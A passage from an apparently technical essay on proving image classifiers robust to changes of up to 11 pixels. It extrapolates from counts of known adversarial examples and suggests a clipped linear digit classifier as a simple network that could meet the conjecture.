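Some of the images may well withstand changes to 11 pixels. The number with known adversarial examples rose from 118 at three pixels to 209 at four, 318 at five and 412 at six. If it kept rising by about 100 with each additional pixel, around 150 of the 1,058 correctly classified images would withstand 11. This is a crude extrapolation, and stronger attacks could break more images, but it suggests that the computation a proof requires may be as much of an obstacle to proving robustness at 11 pixels as the fragility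 of the networks.

That computation can be reduced by training a network for tight bounds, as Chiang and colleagues do, or by starting with a much simpler network. For a linear classifier of digits, the exact formula for linear scores gives the minimum number of changes for every image with very little computation. If a trained linear classifier with reasonable accuracy needed 12 valid changes on even one digit, clipping its inputs would turn it into a piecewise linear network that withstands any 11 changes to that image, whatever their size. This network would be shallow and less accurate than a deep one, but the conjecture covers such networks too.
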